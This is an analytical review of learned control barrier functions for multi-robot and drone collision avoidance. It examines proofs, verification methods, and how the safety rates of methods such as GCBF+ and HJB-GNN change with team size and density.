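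One ablation shows that a barrier can depend on the behaviour it was learned from. DGPPO learns its barrier from runs in which each agent takes its policy's most likely action. When Zhang and colleagues used runs with randomly sampled actions instead, the safety rate fell and the agents performed the task less well. The experiment changed the agents' behaviour but not the size of the team, so it supports the premise of the argument without showing that crowds have the same effect.

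A planner with a correct model of each agent's dynamics can still fail in a larger group, as one method in the *GCBF+* comparison shows. It uses model predictive control, which simulates several steps ahead and picks an action that avoids collisions. Each agent plans with its own equations of motion but assumes that its neighbours will keep their current velocities. The planner's success rate fell sharply as the team grew. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to wrong predictions of the neighbours' motion, which were worst in the environment where agents can change velocity instantly. Crowding rose at the same time, so the test does not isolate this cause.

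Neighbours that behave differently don't always cause a collision. In one hardware test of GCBF+, a small group of drones avoided an obstacle that a person moved arbitrarily among them, although they had no advance knowledge of its path. The test shows some tolerance of unexpected behaviour but not how much, because it used a single obstacle that was the size of a drone and moved no faster than one.

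### Rare violations

Training reduces a loss that is summed or averaged over sampled states, so a condition that fails in only a few of them adds little to the loss. Suppose a barrier network works perfectly except when an agent has three or more neighbours, where it always violates the rate condition by 1. If such states make up 1 in 280 samples, as at the starting positions in *GCBF+*, they add less than 0.004 to the average violation. Correcting them would barely reduce the loss, even though agents in a larger team could normally have three or more neighbours.

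Collisions can also become more common in a crowd when the network makes no new kind of error. An agent in the test with 1,024 agents starts with about 36 times as many neighbours as one in training. Suppose rare violations cause 1 agent in 1,000 to collide during a run at the training density, and each neighbour adds an equal, independent chance of collision. The safety rate would then fall from 99.9% to about 96.5% in the larger test, even if the network handled each neighbour as well as before. A moderate fall in the safety rate is therefore not enough to show that the learned rule has deteriorated.

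Most violations do not end in a collision. If the margin is large, h can fall too fast for a moment and recover, and the small constant γ in the training loss leaves room for minor errors. Collisions happen when a violation occurs near the edge of the safe set and lasts long enough to use up the remaining margin. Agents in a crowd spend more time near that edge.

DGPPO averages only the positive part of each violation. When Zhang and colleagues used the plain average instead, in a task where agents push a package together, the resulting policy was no longer safe. If the average positive violation were exactly zero, the condition would hold in practically every state that the training policy visits, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that learning to satisfy it in all states is hard. Checking a finished network exhaustively is also hard, because verifying neural networks is NP-complete,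 meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general.

GCBF+ also trains on a sum of violations over samples, so the argument applies with or without a dynamics model. The evidence for it is mostly arithmetic, and testing it would require counting violations per encounter at several team sizes. If that rate stayed constant while collisions rose, the extra exposure would explain the increase, but if the rate rose too, one of the other mechanisms would have to be involved.

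### No check before acting

The argument specific to model-free methods starts from the rate condition. Written out for a single agent facing obstacles that do not move, it is

(∂h/∂x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h) ≥ 0

An agent with a learned barrier can calculate h and its slope ∂h/∂x from the network, but to check whether an action u satisfies the condition, it also needs the system dynamics, f and g. Without them it cannot check in advance whether the action its policy proposes is bad, or find a better one. This may not matter in familiar states, where training has already shaped the policy, but in an unfamiliar crowd the policy is more likely to be wrong and the agent has no way to correct it.

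In the corridor, suppose the neighbour brakes fully at 2 m/s² but the agent's policy would have it brake at only 1 m/s². An agent that has the equations can calculate that h′ + h will be −1 and that raising its braking to 1.67 m/s² would satisfy the condition. An agent without them knows only that h is 0.5. It can compare h before and after each step and notice that the margin is shrinking too fast, but by then it has already acted, and the comparison does not show which action would have been right.

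The optional refinement step of Qin and colleagues makes this kind of correction by searching for an adjustment e to the policy's action u that minimises

max(0, −h′ − α(h)) + μ‖e‖²

where h′ is the rate that would follow from the action u + e. The first term is the remaining violation and the second penalises large adjustments. The search starts from e = 0 and follows the gradient until the violation disappears or the permitted number of iterations runs out. Qin and colleagues intended it for just the situation at issue here, in which the environment is too complex for what the policy has learned. DGPPO can't do the same. Zhang and colleagues state that a run-time safety filter is infeasible in their setting because the dynamics are unknown.

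The argument is sound, but it applies only where the model-based method makes such a check. GCBF+ does not, although its training uses the equations of motion. Zhang and colleagues left the check out because h′ includes the neighbours' controls. Each agent's condition depends on the actions of others, whose conditions involve further agents, so the filter becomes one optimisation problem for the entire team. That computation can be distributed, but the researchers consider the existing methods hard to use in real time with many agents. Without the check, GCBF+ is no more able than DGPPO to correct itself in an unfamiliar neighbourhood, so if it turns out to be safer in crowds, the reason cannot be that DGPPO lacks one.

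A method that checks actions at run time still depends on its learned barrier. Suppose that, in the corridor, the network returns h = 2 instead of the true 0.5, perhaps because other neighbours have diluted its attention, but still estimates the slope correctly. With the agent braking at 1 m/s², h′ is −1.5 and h′ + h is 0.5, so the check approves the action. The correct sum is −1, so the check should have rejected it, and this error occurs even though the equations of motion are exact. A run-time check can correct errors in the policy but not errors in the barrier, and the first two mechanisms can damage both networks at once. A barrier computed by hand from the dynamics is less vulnerable because it does not depend on training data.

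To run the check, an agent needs not only its own equations but also knowledge or assumptions about what its neighbours will do. In the original GCBF, this took several rounds of communication. There may also be no permitted action that satisfies the condition, for instance when the constraints from different neighbours conflict. Zhang and colleagues had to allow for this even in training, by adding a term that lets their optimisation violate the condition with a large penalty. With general discrete-time dynamics, the condition need not be linear in the action, so finding an action that satisfies it can be difficult even if the equations are known.

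A check is sometimes possible even without equations of motion, because a second network can predict the effect of each action, as in the aircraft-pair barrier of Squires and colleagues. But that network also learns from samples, so its predictions could fail in unfamiliar crowds, as the policy's actions do. The equations of motion for a single vehicle stay the same however many others surround it, unless the vehicles affect one another physically, for instance through a drone's downwash. Their independence from group size is the best reason to expect an advantage from using a model at run time.

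A fair test of that advantage would keep the policy and the barrier fixed and switch only the check on and off at each team size. Qin and colleagues' refinement step makes this test possible. Comparing GCBF+ with DGPPO cannot replace the test, because the two are trained differently and neither runs a check.

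## Can one barrier function be proved safe for any number of agents?

A single barrier function can certify the safety of teams of any size, provided that it is valid in every neighbourhood an agent could have. Zhang and colleagues proved this for the type of barrier that GCBF+ is designed to learn, and they describe it as the first result to cover any team size with one function. The proof does not show whether training with 8 agents produces such a barrier.

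Earlier proofs each covered a team of one fixed size. Qin and colleagues showed in 2021 that a team is safe if every agent has its own barrier and satisfies its own condition, because the smallest of the agents' barrier values then acts as a barrier for the whole team. Zhang and colleagues' 2023 method, GCBF, uses one barrier for all agents, but its formal definition includes an input for every agent in the team, with constants replacing the inputs of agents out of range. The barriers for 8 and 1,000 agents therefore have different numbers of inputs, and a proof for one doesn't apply to the other.

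### When a neighbour comes into range

An agent's barrier function h depends on which neighbours it can sense, and these change as the agents move. Suppose h is 0.3 for an agent with one neighbour, then falls to −0.1 when a second comes into range at high speed. The rate condition limits how fast h can fall while the neighbours stay the same, but not how far it can drop when they change. The agent can therefore satisfy the condition at every instant before and after the change and still end up outside the safe set.

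Jumps in h also distort training. Each estimate of h′ uses two values of h, taken 0.03 seconds apart in most of the GCBF+ simulations, so a drop of 0.4 gives an estimate of about −13 per second, which no amount of braking could offset. In the 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues criticise MACBF for approximating h′ without accounting for changes in the neighbour list.

Qin and colleagues knew that h′ does not exist at those moments. They appeal to a theory of nonsmooth barriers, which replaces the ordinary slope with a generalised one. That works for a function with kinks, but a condition that holds at almost every instant doesn't rule out a jump. A step function, for example, has a slope of zero everywhere except at the step.

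### The graph control barrier function

Zhang and colleagues avoid the jumps by restricting which functions count as barriers. The barrier takes the states of the M nearest nodes, counting the agent itself, where a node is either an agent or a point where a laser beam from the agent hits an obstacle. M − 1 is the largest number of neighbours an agent can have without any collisions in the neighbourhood. A constant fills any empty places, so the number of inputs is the same for every team.

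A smooth function h of these inputs is a graph control barrier function if some α and some policy, which each agent can run from its own neighbourhood, give

h′ + α(h) ≥ 0

for every agent, in every state of every team with N ≥ M. Here h′ includes the motion of the neighbours as well as the agent's own. Two more conditions make distant agents irrelevant. Moving a node that is at distance R or more must not change h, so the gradient of h with respect to that node is zero. Removing the node from the list must not change h either.

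The paper gives one way to build such a function:

h = ξ₁( Σ w(x_i, x_j) · ξ₂(x_i, x_j) )

Each neighbour j contributes a set of features ξ₂, multiplied by a weight w that depends only on the states of that neighbour and of agent i. The function ξ₁ turns the sum of these contributions into a single number. The weight and its slope must both be zero at distance R and beyond. For a neighbour at distance d, one suitable choice up to R is w = (1 − d²/R²)². With R = 0.5, this weight is 0.92 at a distance of 0.1, 0.56 at 0.25, 0.04 at 0.45 and 0 at 0.5, where its slope is also zero. The simpler weight 1 − d/R also reaches zero at R, but its slope there is not zero, so h would have a kink whenever a neighbour came into range.

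Ignoring distant agents limits how fast an agent can safely move. An agent 0.51 away contributes nothing to h, however fast it is approaching, so h must be negative for any agent moving too fast to stop within its sensing range, even before it senses another agent. Two agents that meet head-on in the corridor first sense each other with 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 of free space between them. If each moves at speed s and can brake at a rate a, they need a combined distance of s²/a to stop, so with a = 1 neither may go faster than about 0.63. Zhang and colleagues assume that R is large enough for an agent to stay safe once it observes an obstacle.

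### The lemma and the theorem

The theorem relies on a lemma that h changes smoothly as the team moves, even though its list of inputs changes abruptly. As long as no agents collide, a neighbour can join or leave the list only at distance R, because the list has room for M neighbours, the most that can fit within R without a collision. At that distance, adding or removing a neighbour leaves h unchanged, and the neighbour's motion contributes nothing to h′, so neither h nor h′ jumps when the list changes.

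The printed proof goes slightly further than this by setting the rates just before and just after the change to zero, although the other neighbours are still moving and will usually make them nonzero. The lemma requires only that the two rates be equal, which the conditions ensure.

Theorem 1 assumes a graph barrier h that, for any team size, is non-negative for all agents only when no agent is in collision. Under this assumption, a team of any size stays free of collisions for ever if h ≥ 0 for every agent at the start and the team's controls satisfy every agent's rate condition from then on. The proof divides time into intervals in which no agent's neighbour list changes. Within each interval, the ordinary barrier argument keeps every h non-negative. Because h does not jump when an interval ends, the next one also begins with every h non-negative, and the argument repeats. The theorem also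 covers teams smaller than M, because they are equivalent to larger teams whose extra members are out of range.

The proof relies on positions changing continuously. Agents' positions do, but the point where a laser beam hits an obstacle may not. As an agent passes the corner of a box, a beam that was missing the box can suddenly hit it at a distance of 0.3, well inside R. The proof treats these hit points like agents, so it seems more reliable for collisions between agents than for collisions with obstacles.

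### What the theorem takes for granted

One agent's control appears in the rate conditions of all its neighbours, and these conditions must hold at once within the control limits. They can conflict, as the corridor example with a third vehicle showed. If the agents can no longer avoid a collision, a valid barrier must already be negative for at least one of them. Zhang and colleagues raise the problem of conflicting conditions for methods with a separate barrier for each pair of agents, but the graph barrier does not remove this problem, because its definition simply requires that a solution exist.

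It also requires agents to find the solution separately, each acting on what it senses. A central computer with a view of the whole team might find a joint set of controls in a state where separate agents would not.

The theorem also assumes that controls vary smoothly with the state. A policy network whose output jumps when a neighbour comes into range would break this assumption, so the policy, like the barrier, has to reduce a neighbour's influence gradually to zero with distance. The theorem applies to continuous time, whereas simulated and real agents update their controls in steps.

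Zhang and colleagues' definition of a barrier requires the rate condition to hold in every team of M agents or more. Even if someone checked a barrier in every possible state of an 8-agent team and found no violation, it would not yet meet the definition. Their statement that certification can now carry over from a small team to a large one is therefore easy to misread. The theorem shows that a valid barrier keeps a team of any size safe, but not that training with 8 agents produces a valid barrier. Zhang and colleagues call the trained network a candidate, and they consider it "difficult, if not impossible" to verify formally that their method always keeps the system safe.

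### Eight agents in training, 85 in a neighbourhood

The size of this gap depends on M. The count that follows is not from the paper, but it uses the paper's values of R = 0.5 and r = 0.05. Agents avoid collision if their centres are more than 0.1 apart. The densest regular arrangement in a plane is hexagonal, like oranges in a tray. With an agent at the centre and a spacing just over 0.1, the middle row has 9 agents within the sensing radius, and the rows on each side of it have 10, 9, 8, 7 and 4. The total is

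9 + 2 × (10 + 9 + 8 + 7 + 4) = 85

including the agent itself. Less regular arrangements may fit a few more, so M is at least 85. Laser hits add to it, since each agent in the two-dimensional obstacle tests has 32 beams. In three dimensions, a similar estimate by volume gives about 740 agents.

The definition therefore requires the rate condition to hold with any number of neighbours from 0 to 84, but agents in the 8-agent training team rarely started with more than two.

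A neighbourhood of 85 is an extreme case. Agents packed that tightly can barely move, and the most crowded two-dimensional test had an average of about 13 within range. A proof for fewer neighbours would cover most practical situations. If someone verified a barrier for up to 20 neighbours, the proof would guarantee safety for a team of any size as long as no agent had more than 20.

The theorem makes verification a finite task, because one can check a single agent's surroundings instead of teams of every size. Those surroundings extend to two sensing radii, since each neighbour's control depends on its own neighbours, and about 360 agents could fit in that area. If each has four state variables, as in the simplest model with acceleration, the check involves more than 1,400 variables. That is a very large problem for a neural network verifier, but it doesn't grow with the size of the team.

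### Does attention meet the conditions?

GCBF+ uses softmax attention, with the weight e^s / Σ e^s for a neighbour with score s. Zhang and colleagues write that graph attention has the pairwise form given above. Taken literally it does not, because the divisor depends on every neighbour. But the weighted average is also a ratio of two sums,

(Σ e^s · v) / (Σ e^s)

where v stands for a neighbour's features and every term depends on one pair of agents only. If ξ₂ returns v together with the number 1, and ξ₁ begins by dividing one sum by the other, the average has the required form with w = e^s.

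The weight w has to be exactly zero at R, but e^s is positive for every finite score, so a neighbour that comes into range always shifts h a little. If the neighbour were the only item on the list, softmax would give it a weight of 1 at any distance. The designers also enter each agent's goal as a node, so the list always has another item to take up most of the weight. If the goal has a score of 0 and the neighbour a score of −7, the neighbour's weight is about 0.001. But even a shift of 0.001 in h within 0.03 seconds appears as a rate of about 0.03, which is more than the margin γ of 0.02 in the training loss.

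The GCBF+ paper plots attention weights fading near R on several trajectories, which is the evidence that the method meets the conditions in practice. This fading makes large jumps unlikely on those trajectories. The plots cannot show that the weights are exactly zero, or that they fade in the same way in every neighbourhood of up to 85 agents. Small shifts may also add up in a crowd, where neighbours constantly come and go.

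A small design change could close this gap. If the network multiplied each neighbour's e^s by a factor that falls to zero as d reaches R, such as (1 − d²/R²)², before dividing, and left the goal's term unchanged, both conditions would hold exactly at any team size. The rate condition would still need a separate proof.

### What MACBF's error bound covers

Four years before VSMANC, a method described below, Qin and colleagues had offered a statistical guarantee in place of a proof for every state. Suppose agent i has z_i independent training trajectories, and the learned barrier and policy satisfy all the barrier conditions on them with a margin of γ. Let ε_i be the probability that the agent violates a condition somewhere on a new trajectory from the same distribution. With probability at least 1 − δ, every agent then has

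ε_i ≤ μ_i · (log³ z_i / γ²) · C_i² + μ_i · log(N · log(4b/γ) / δ) / z_i

The Rademacher complexity C_i measures how well networks of the chosen type could fit random labels. The constant b limits how large the barrier expressions can get, and the theorem does not specify the value of the constant μ_i. More data lowers the bound, while a more flexible network or a smaller margin raises it.

N appears in the formula only because the statement has to hold for all N agents at once, and it enters only through a logarithm. Going from 8 agents to 1,024 adds log 128, or about 4.9, to the numerator of the last term. With 10,000 trajectories per agent, the bound rises by only 0.0005·μ_i. This compares a team of 8 trained on its own trajectories with a team of 1,024 trained on its own. The bound does not cover a policy trained among 8 agents and then run among 1,024, because the larger team produces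 a different distribution of trajectories.

The theory also gives every agent its own barrier and policy, so a result for a team of 8 doesn't cover a ninth agent. In the experiments, Qin and colleagues created the extra agents by copying the trained networks. Even if an error rate of 0.001 per agent did carry over, its sum over 1,024 agents exceeds 100%, so it wouldn't rule out any error rate for the team as a whole.

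An earlier version of the paper presents the bound in the main text as a generalisation guarantee for the learned barriers. A later version moves it to an appendix, adds the caveat about the training distribution, and leaves a systematic analysis of repeated retraining to future work. Neither version covers a change in the number of agents, N.

### Checking a trained barrier

A different group, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), applied a formal verifier to a learned multi-agent barrier in *Learning Verified Safe Neural Network Controllers for Multi-Agent Path Finding*. Their method, VSMANC, trains a barrier and a controller together and treats the dynamics as unknown. Each agent observes a grid centred on itself, with a 1 in each occupied cell and a 0 in the rest. The grid stays the same size however many neighbours there are, so it gives the verifier the fixed number of inputs it needs.

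The full network is too complicated to verify, so the researchers train a small, simple network to imitate it. Marabou, a widely used verification tool, then checks three statements about the copy:

- h is non-negative at every permitted starting state;
- h is negative at every dangerous state;
- h is non-negative at every state that a worst-case calculation classes as safe.

If a statement is false, Marabou returns counterexamples, and the researchers retrain the full network on them.

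Searching for counterexamples helps. With 32 drones on a map of random obstacles, the safety rate was 0.99 with retraining on the counterexamples and 0.90 without it. After five rounds, in the setting that pushed hardest on each counterexample, retraining on the verifier's counterexamples gave 0.998, while retraining on randomly sampled ones gave 0.968.

The guarantee is much weaker than the word "verified" suggests, because none of the three statements is the rate condition. In the corridor, the distance between two agents minus a fixed threshold would pass all three checks, even though it is positive for pairs that can no longer stop in time. The worst-case calculation adds a buffer to the collision distance, but the buffer depends on top speed, not braking. If an agent has a 10% chance of taking the worst action at each step and the designer tolerates a 0.1% chance of collision, the buffer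 is the distance covered in three steps at top speed.

VSMANC's barrier could not pass a check of the rate condition anyway. It depends only on positions, while the drones in the simulations control their acceleration. As with the distance barrier in the corridor, no action can change h′ at the instant it is taken.

The copy also matches the full network only roughly. Zhang, Li and colleagues drew 100 random states and compared which ones each network marked as violating the safety constraints. The best copy had an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. If it wrongly flagged as many states as it missed, it would miss about three in ten of the states that the full network flags. The researchers acknowledge that copying may reduce rigour and weaken the guarantee.

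The VSMANC paper does not state a team size for the verified result. The three statements concern one agent and its grid, so a check over all possible grids would cover any number of neighbours in view, and in that limited sense any team size. VSMANC was trained with 8 drones and tested with 4 to 1,024, and it had higher safety rates than MACBF under the same conditions. Those rates are measured, and the verifier's result does not cover collisions in any of the tests.

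Repeated runs can support only a limited statistical guarantee. In a simulated outdoor scene with 10 drones, VSMANC completed 20 runs without a collision. At 95% confidence, the collision rate could still be as high as 14% of runs. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 runs without a collision, and the result would apply only to that number of drones, in that scene, with starting positions drawn in the same way.

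Work on both kinds of guarantee continues. *Hybrid Safety Verification of Multi-Agent Systems using ψ-Weighted CBFs and PAC Guarantees* (2025) covers multi-agent barriers with "probably approximately correct" guarantees, which allow a small error rate and hold with a stated confidence. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) covers neural certificates for systems with many interacting parts. It cites methods for exactly verifying neural barriers and for bounding their derivatives. Checking the rate condition requires such bounds, and for a graph barrier they would have to hold with dozens of neighbours in range.

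## How have barriers trained with known dynamics fared in larger groups?

The evidence on whether a barrier trained among 8 agents is valid in a crowd comes from simulations, because the theorem for graph barriers does not show that it is. MACBF, GCBF, GCBF+ and the newer HJB-GNN all use the equations of motion in training. With GCBF+, over 98% of agents succeeded in a team 128 times the training size when they were about as spread out as in training. In much denser teams, the share of agents that collide has ranged from almost none to more than 40%, depending on the method and the vehicle.

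### MACBF and GCBF

Qin and colleagues presented MACBF in 2021 as the first framework to learn barriers and policies jointly for a team. They trained it with 8 agents, ran it with up to 1,024, and reported low collision rates for ground robots and drones. Their ground-robot tests kept the density similar, so they mainly showed that adding agents did little harm at that density. They also measured safety as an average over time steps, so brief collisions had little effect on the score.

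Two years later Zhang and colleagues compared MACBF, under the name MDCBF, with their own GCBF. They scored both by the stricter success rate and found that MACBF's performance dropped significantly as they added agents. One reason they give is that MACBF's networks cannot distinguish other agents from obstacles. In the corridor example, the stopping distance doubles if only one of the two agents brakes. An agent whose network cannot make this distinction must therefore brake either too late for an obstacle or earlier than necessary for another agent that would also brake.

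GCBF marks each nearby item as an agent or an obstacle. It uses a nominal controller until the barrier detects danger, then switches to a learned one. Zhang and colleagues trained it with 16 agents. In teams of fewer than 500, its success rate was up to three times that of the other methods. Above 1,000 agents, its success rate was between 50% and 100%, while the others were close to zero.

Those large teams were not very crowded. According to the later GCBF+ paper, the test areas had sides of 32 in two dimensions and 16 in three. With 1,024 agents, that is 1 agent per unit of area or 0.25 per unit of volume.

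When Zhang and colleagues retested GCBF for the GCBF+ paper, its success rate was below 10% in environments with nonlinear dynamics. They had made the test areas smaller and removed the run-time refinement step, which does not work when controls have limits. GCBF's success rate with 1,000 agents can therefore be above 50% or below 10%, depending on the test.

Crowding caused only part of the drop. The GCBF+ paper includes tests of two simple types of motion, at the same team sizes and in the same area. A single-integrator agent sets its velocity directly and can stop at once, while a double-integrator agent sets its acceleration and needs distance to stop. GCBF did about as well as GCBF+ with the single integrator but far worse with the double integrator. Since the number and density of agents were identical, the difference must have come from how GCBF handles momentum.

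Chuchu Fan of MIT co-wrote all three papers, so each reassessment of an older method came from a team that included one of that method's designers and was proposing a replacement. The results may still be right, but they are not independent replications.

### What GCBF+ changed

GCBF+ addresses the momentum problem by using simulated runs to label states. With the double integrator, Zhang and colleagues varied the length of these runs from 4 time steps, or 0.12 seconds, to 64. Runs of 4 steps lowered the safety rate, because an agent can already be unable to avoid a collision that is more than 0.12 seconds away. Between 8 and 32 steps, the length made almost no difference. At 64 steps, the safety rate was 100% and the reaching rate was 98%, which the researchers attribute to a more cautious policy that needed longer training.

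The other change is that the policy imitates a safety-filtered controller instead of the nominal one. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with one agent and one obstacle. When the policy imitated the nominal controller, a small weight on imitation made the agent overcautious, a large weight made it unsafe, and only a value in between worked well. The weight mattered much less with the filtered controller.

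GCBF+ adds the policy network's output to that of the nominal controller, so the network only has to learn a correction. Training took about three hours on one graphics card. The same network ran on every agent in every test, with no retraining for larger teams.

The safety of GCBF+ still depends on a constant, α, which its designers choose and which controls how quickly an agent may use up its safety margin. In the double-integrator tests, results changed little for values between 0.1 and 10. Fewer agents reached their goals when α was 0.01, and more collided when it was 100, because a large α lets an agent approach danger faster than its limited controls can correct.

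### From 8 to 1,024 agents in a fixed area

For the main test, Zhang and colleagues removed all obstacles, kept the area fixed and raised the number of agents from 8 to 1,024. They used five types of dynamics:

- the single integrator and the double integrator, both in two dimensions;
- the Dubins car, a simple vehicle that turns and accelerates, also in two dimensions;
- a drone with linear dynamics, in three dimensions;
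- a model of the Crazyflie, a small research drone, with twelve state variables and nonlinear dynamics.

Each agent's start and goal were random points in the area. A run lasted 4,096 time steps, or about two minutes at 0.03 seconds per step. The researchers trained three policies from different random seeds and ran each on 32 layouts, so every reported rate is an average over 96 runs.

GCBF+ had the highest safety rate in the denser tests, although a cautious hand-made barrier came close in the smaller teams where the researchers could test it. With more than 1,000 agents, Zhang and colleagues report a safety rate above 80% for GCBF+, the best in the comparison. At that rate, up to about 200 of 1,024 agents could still have collided during a two-minute run.

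The reaching rate also fell as the team grew, faster than for some less safe methods. GCBF+ relies on its nominal controller to make progress, and that controller cannot resolve deadlocks. If two agents meet in the corridor, the nominal controller pushes both forward and the safety correction holds both back, so they stand still. Zhang and colleagues suggest that such deadlocks become more frequent with density. A deadlock lowers the success rate because the agents don't arrive, but it doesn't violate the safety constraint.

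Every method tested did worse with nonlinear dynamics than with linear ones. GCBF+'s success rate fell well below its linear results, to just over 55%, but its lead over the other methods was largest here. It beat GCBF by 55 percentage points and InforMARL by 44 on the Dubins car, and by 65 and 45 points on the Crazyflie.

### How crowded the GCBF+ tests were

The table compares density in training and testing, based on the paper's settings. It uses the same estimate of expected neighbours as before, with a sensing radius of 0.5 throughout.

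| Setting | Agents | Side length | Density | Density relative to training | Expected neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D training | 8 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Single and double integrator, no obstacles | 1,024 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 12.6 |
| Dubins car, no obstacles | 1,024 | 16 | 4 | 8 | 3.1 |
| Double integrator, with obstacles | 256 | 16 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Double integrator, with obstacles | 1,024 | 32 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
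| 3D training | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both drones, no obstacles | 1,024 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 8.4 |
| Linear drone, with obstacles | 256 | 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Linear drone, with obstacles | 1,024 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The fixed-area tests began with teams sparser than those in training. Eight agents in a square with sides of 8 have a density of 0.125, a quarter of the training value. The density matched training at 32 agents, or at 128 in the larger area used for the Dubins car. So although N and density both rose 128-fold across the tests, the most crowded double-integrator team was only 32 times as dense as the training team.

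The Dubins car had a lower success rate than the double integrator, even though it had four times as much space per agent. Density alone therefore cannot explain how hard a test was. A Dubins car has to turn before it can move sideways, while a double integrator can accelerate in any direction, so the car may be in more danger with three neighbours than the double integrator is with twelve.

The obstacle tests gave the best headline result, a success rate of over 98% with 1,024 agents and 128 obstacles. But those agents were only twice as dense as in training in two dimensions, and sparser in three. The obstacles were no denser than in training, which had 8 obstacles in an area of 16, or 0.5 per unit of area. The density of 128 obstacles was the same in the test with 256 agents, and only 0.125 in the test with 1,024.

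This makes the result good evidence about team size but weak evidence about crowding. The agents also travelled much farther than in training. Two random points in a square are on average about 0.52 side lengths apart, so a typical trip was about 17 units long in the large area and 2 in training. If the other agents stood still, an agent would come within sensing range of about 17 of them on the longer trip and 1 on the shorter. More than 98% of agents still arrived without a collision, which suggests that making a team 128 times larger causes little difficulty when each agent's surroundings remain similar to those in training.

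### How HJB-GNN balances safety and progress

In July 2026, a group at the National University of Singapore presented a method called HJB-GNN at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems. Their paper, *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning*, argues that GCBF+ depends too heavily on a fixed nominal controller and looks only one step ahead. HJB-GNN also learns how to reach the goal.

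It does this with a value function V, which estimates the total future cost of getting an agent from its current position to its goal. The cost combines squared distance from the goal and squared control effort. The method is named after the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, which the true value function satisfies at every state. Training reduces V's error in that equation and fits a graph barrier h with nearly the same losses and labels as GCBF+.

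For an agent with one control input, the desired control is

u = −(g / 2c) · (V_e − λh_x)

Here V_e is the slope of the value function, h_x is the slope of the barrier with respect to the agent's own state, g is the effect of the control and c is the weight on control effort. The first term steers towards the goal and the second away from danger. The multiplier λ sets the balance between them. To find it, let m be the value of h′ + α(h) if the agent used only the goal-seeking term. If m is zero or positive, goal-seeking is already safe and λ is 0. Otherwise

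λ = −m / ω, with ω = (g·h_x)² / 2c

Suppose the agent and its neighbour are 6 m apart in the corridor and closing at 6 m/s. The neighbour brakes fully, and the goal-seeking term alone would make the agent brake at 1 m/s². Then m is −1, and each extra 1 m/s² of braking raises h′ by 1.5. With c = 0.5, ω is 2.25 and λ is 0.44, which adds 0.67 m/s² of braking. The total of 1.67 m/s² is just enough to satisfy the condition.

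An ordinary safety filter would give the same answer if its nominal controller were the goal-seeking term. Both problems minimise a quadratic cost under the same linear condition, so λ is the multiplier that the filter would compute anyway. The more important differences from GCBF+ seem to be that the goal-seeking term is learned and that the policy's loss also includes the error in the value-function equation, although the Singapore group presents the adjustment of λ as the main advance.

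Computing λ requires the neighbours' controls, which an agent doesn't have at run time. The researchers therefore train a policy network to imitate the formula from local observations alone. At run time each agent uses only this network, as in GCBF+, and nothing checks its actions against the equations of motion.

*Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* includes a theorem that agents using the exact formula avoid collisions and converge to their goals in a team of any size. The theorem assumes a valid graph barrier that the agent's own control always affects, and a smooth value function that solves the constrained problem. As with the GCBF+ theorem, the collision-avoidance guarantee may not apply to the trained barrier, because training does not establish that the barrier is valid. The formula also does not limit the controls. If the neighbour in the corridor brakes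 at only 1 m/s², the formula requires this agent to brake at 2.67 m/s², but its brakes can supply only 2 m/s².

The half about reaching goals needs an even stronger assumption. V depends only on an agent's offset from its goal, so it assigns the same value to an agent with a clear path and to one that has to detour around a wall. No function of the offset alone can be correct for both. The researchers write that their losses only encourage the required properties, and they leave a rigorous numerical method to other work.

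### GCBF+ and HJB-GNN in denser teams

The Singapore group trained both methods with 8 agents and 8 obstacles, then tested them on teams of 32 to 320 agents without obstacles. In two dimensions, they used the double integrator in a square with sides of 4.5 m. The table gives the success rates, with densities added for comparison with the training density of 0.5.

| Agents | Density per m² | Density relative to training | GCBF+ | HJB-GNN |
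|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1.6 | 3 | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 6 | 98.3% | 99.5% |
| 128 | 6.3 | 13 | 96.3% | 99.1% |
| 192 | 9.5 | 19 | 92.6% | 96.7% |
| 256 | 12.6 | 25 | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 320 | 15.8 | 32 | 74.5% | 89.6% |

*Safe Multi-Agent Navigation via Constrained HJB-Informed Learning* describes these teams as 1.6 to 16 times as dense as in training. Those figures match the teams' densities in agents per square metre, but the paper's settings give a range of about 3 to 32 times the training density.

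With up to 64 agents, the two methods performed nearly equally. In the densest team, GCBF+'s safety rate was below 85%, so most of its unsuccessful agents had collided. HJB-GNN's safety rate stayed close to 100%, and most of its unsuccessful agents had avoided collisions but not reached their goals.

As the number of agents rose from 64 to 320, GCBF+'s failure rate grew faster than the average number of neighbours, which increased about fivefold. If each neighbour had added an equal, independent chance of failure, the share of unsuccessful agents would have risen from 1.75% to about 8.6%, but it rose to 25.6%. A constant risk per neighbour is therefore not enough to explain the increase. The learned policy may have got worse, but agents in a crowd also encounter several neighbours at once more often, and deadlocks count as failures too.

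The Crazyflie tests put up to 320 drones in a cube with sides of 2 m, at 40 times the training density. With 320 drones, the safety rate of GCBF+ fell below 60% and its success rate below 55%. For HJB-GNN, both rates were above 90% in most of the less crowded tests and stayed above 78% with 320 drones, though as many as one drone in five may still have collided.

The sensing radius in these three-dimensional tests was 1 m, twice that in the GCBF+ paper. Allowing for the walls, a drone at a random position in the cube could sense about 28% of the others, or 88 neighbours in the densest test and 2 in training. In the GCBF+ paper's most crowded drone test, a drone could sense about 8. The results below 60% therefore come from a test in which drones had far more neighbours within sensing range as well as less space, and it isn't possible to tell how much each contributed.

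### Team size or crowding?

Two comparisons across these tests help to separate the effect of the number of agents from that of their density. The first involves GCBF+ with the double integrator. The original paper placed 1,024 agents in a square with sides of 8, or 16 agents per unit of area, and reported a safety rate above 80%. The Singapore test placed 320 agents in a smaller square at almost the same density, and the rate was below 85%. These figures show no large effect from tripling the number of agents, but they are only bounds and come from separately trained policies.

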